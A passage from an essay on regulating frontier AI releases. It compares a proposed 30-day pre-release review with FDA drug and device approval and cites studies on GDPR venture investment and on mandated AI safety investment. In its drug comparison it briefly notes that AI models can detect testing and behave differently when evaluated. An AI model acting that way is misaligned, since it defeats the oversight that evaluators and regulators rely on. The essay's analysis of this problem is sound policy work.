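Researchers have more data on how investors reacted to the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) tracks monthly venture capital deals from 2014 to 2020. American investors' monthly deals in European start-ups fell from about 80 to about 50, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350.

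We would expect that if the law had made European start-ups less attractive. But European investors also made fewer deals in American start-ups, which suggests that something besides the law was making them cautious. Privacy rules also affect a company for as long as it handles personal data, whereas a pre-release test happens at one point. The study suggests that investors may respond to a European law in ways that wouldn't show up in release dates, but its numbers can't be used to estimate the effect of a 30-day review.

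For AI safety rules themselves, recent work includes theory. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is a mathematical model of a company that provides an AI model and of other firms that build products on it. One version of the rule requires an audit of the provider, which has to reach at least a safety investment of *n*₀. The provider then invests

*n*\* = max(*n*₀, *the amount it would have chosen anyway*).

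An audit that requires 5 units of safety investment changes nothing for a provider that would have invested 8. If the audit requires 10, the provider invests 10, and the firms that build on its model can do less safety work of their own. If the requirement is too strict, the provider leaves the market.

So the same rule can have no effect, improve safety or remove a product from the market, depending on how high the government sets the required level. The model doesn't show where real companies stand, but it does show how both sides can be right about different rules. California's law requires little that the leading labs weren't already doing, while a ban on any AI model with a known jailbreak might leave none on sale.

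### Where the comparison with drugs and devices breaks down

A device that waits 7.2 months has usually been under development for years and will sell for years. Stern calculates that the wait equals 16% to 21% of the time the first device is expected to be the only one on the market. A 30-day wait would be a much larger share of a frontier model's life. OpenAI released Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, so 30 days would have been more than half the interval.

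The company wouldn't necessarily lose half its sales, because if each model in a series waits 30 days, its successor also arrives 30 days late, and each still has 56 days as the newest model. The company does lose sales if a rival escapes the review or if the delay applies to only one model. Device makers also have to choose between launching late and not launching at all, but their customers usually can't switch to another supplier's product within a day.

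A bigger difference is that AI developers change their models all the time, while the design of a stent reviewed by the FDA stays mostly fixed. Lee and colleagues describe a 2019 FDA proposal for medical AI software, under which the agency would review a product before sale and then review changes to its algorithm as they came. Frontier models would need something similar. Treating each update as a new product would multiply the delays that Stern measured, while never reviewing updates would miss abilities that a developer added after the first review.

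Drug regulators also have a more reliable test. A large trial with a comparison group can show whether a drug works, and patients don't change their behavior to get the drug approved. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Extra weeks of testing may therefore add less information about a model than about a drug. That would weaken the case for long reviews, but it would also make passing a short one less reassuring.

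Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the harm. Patients and their doctors can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Customers who want a model released sooner are accepting risk for other people as well as themselves, so their impatience is a weaker argument for speed than a patient's.

Finally, Stern could study only devices the FDA had approved. Companies that gave up during the review, or never applied because they expected it to take too long, don't appear in her data. She had asked the FDA for nonpublic records that might reveal some of them. A study of AI release dates would have the same gap unless developers reported the models they had finished but decided not to submit.
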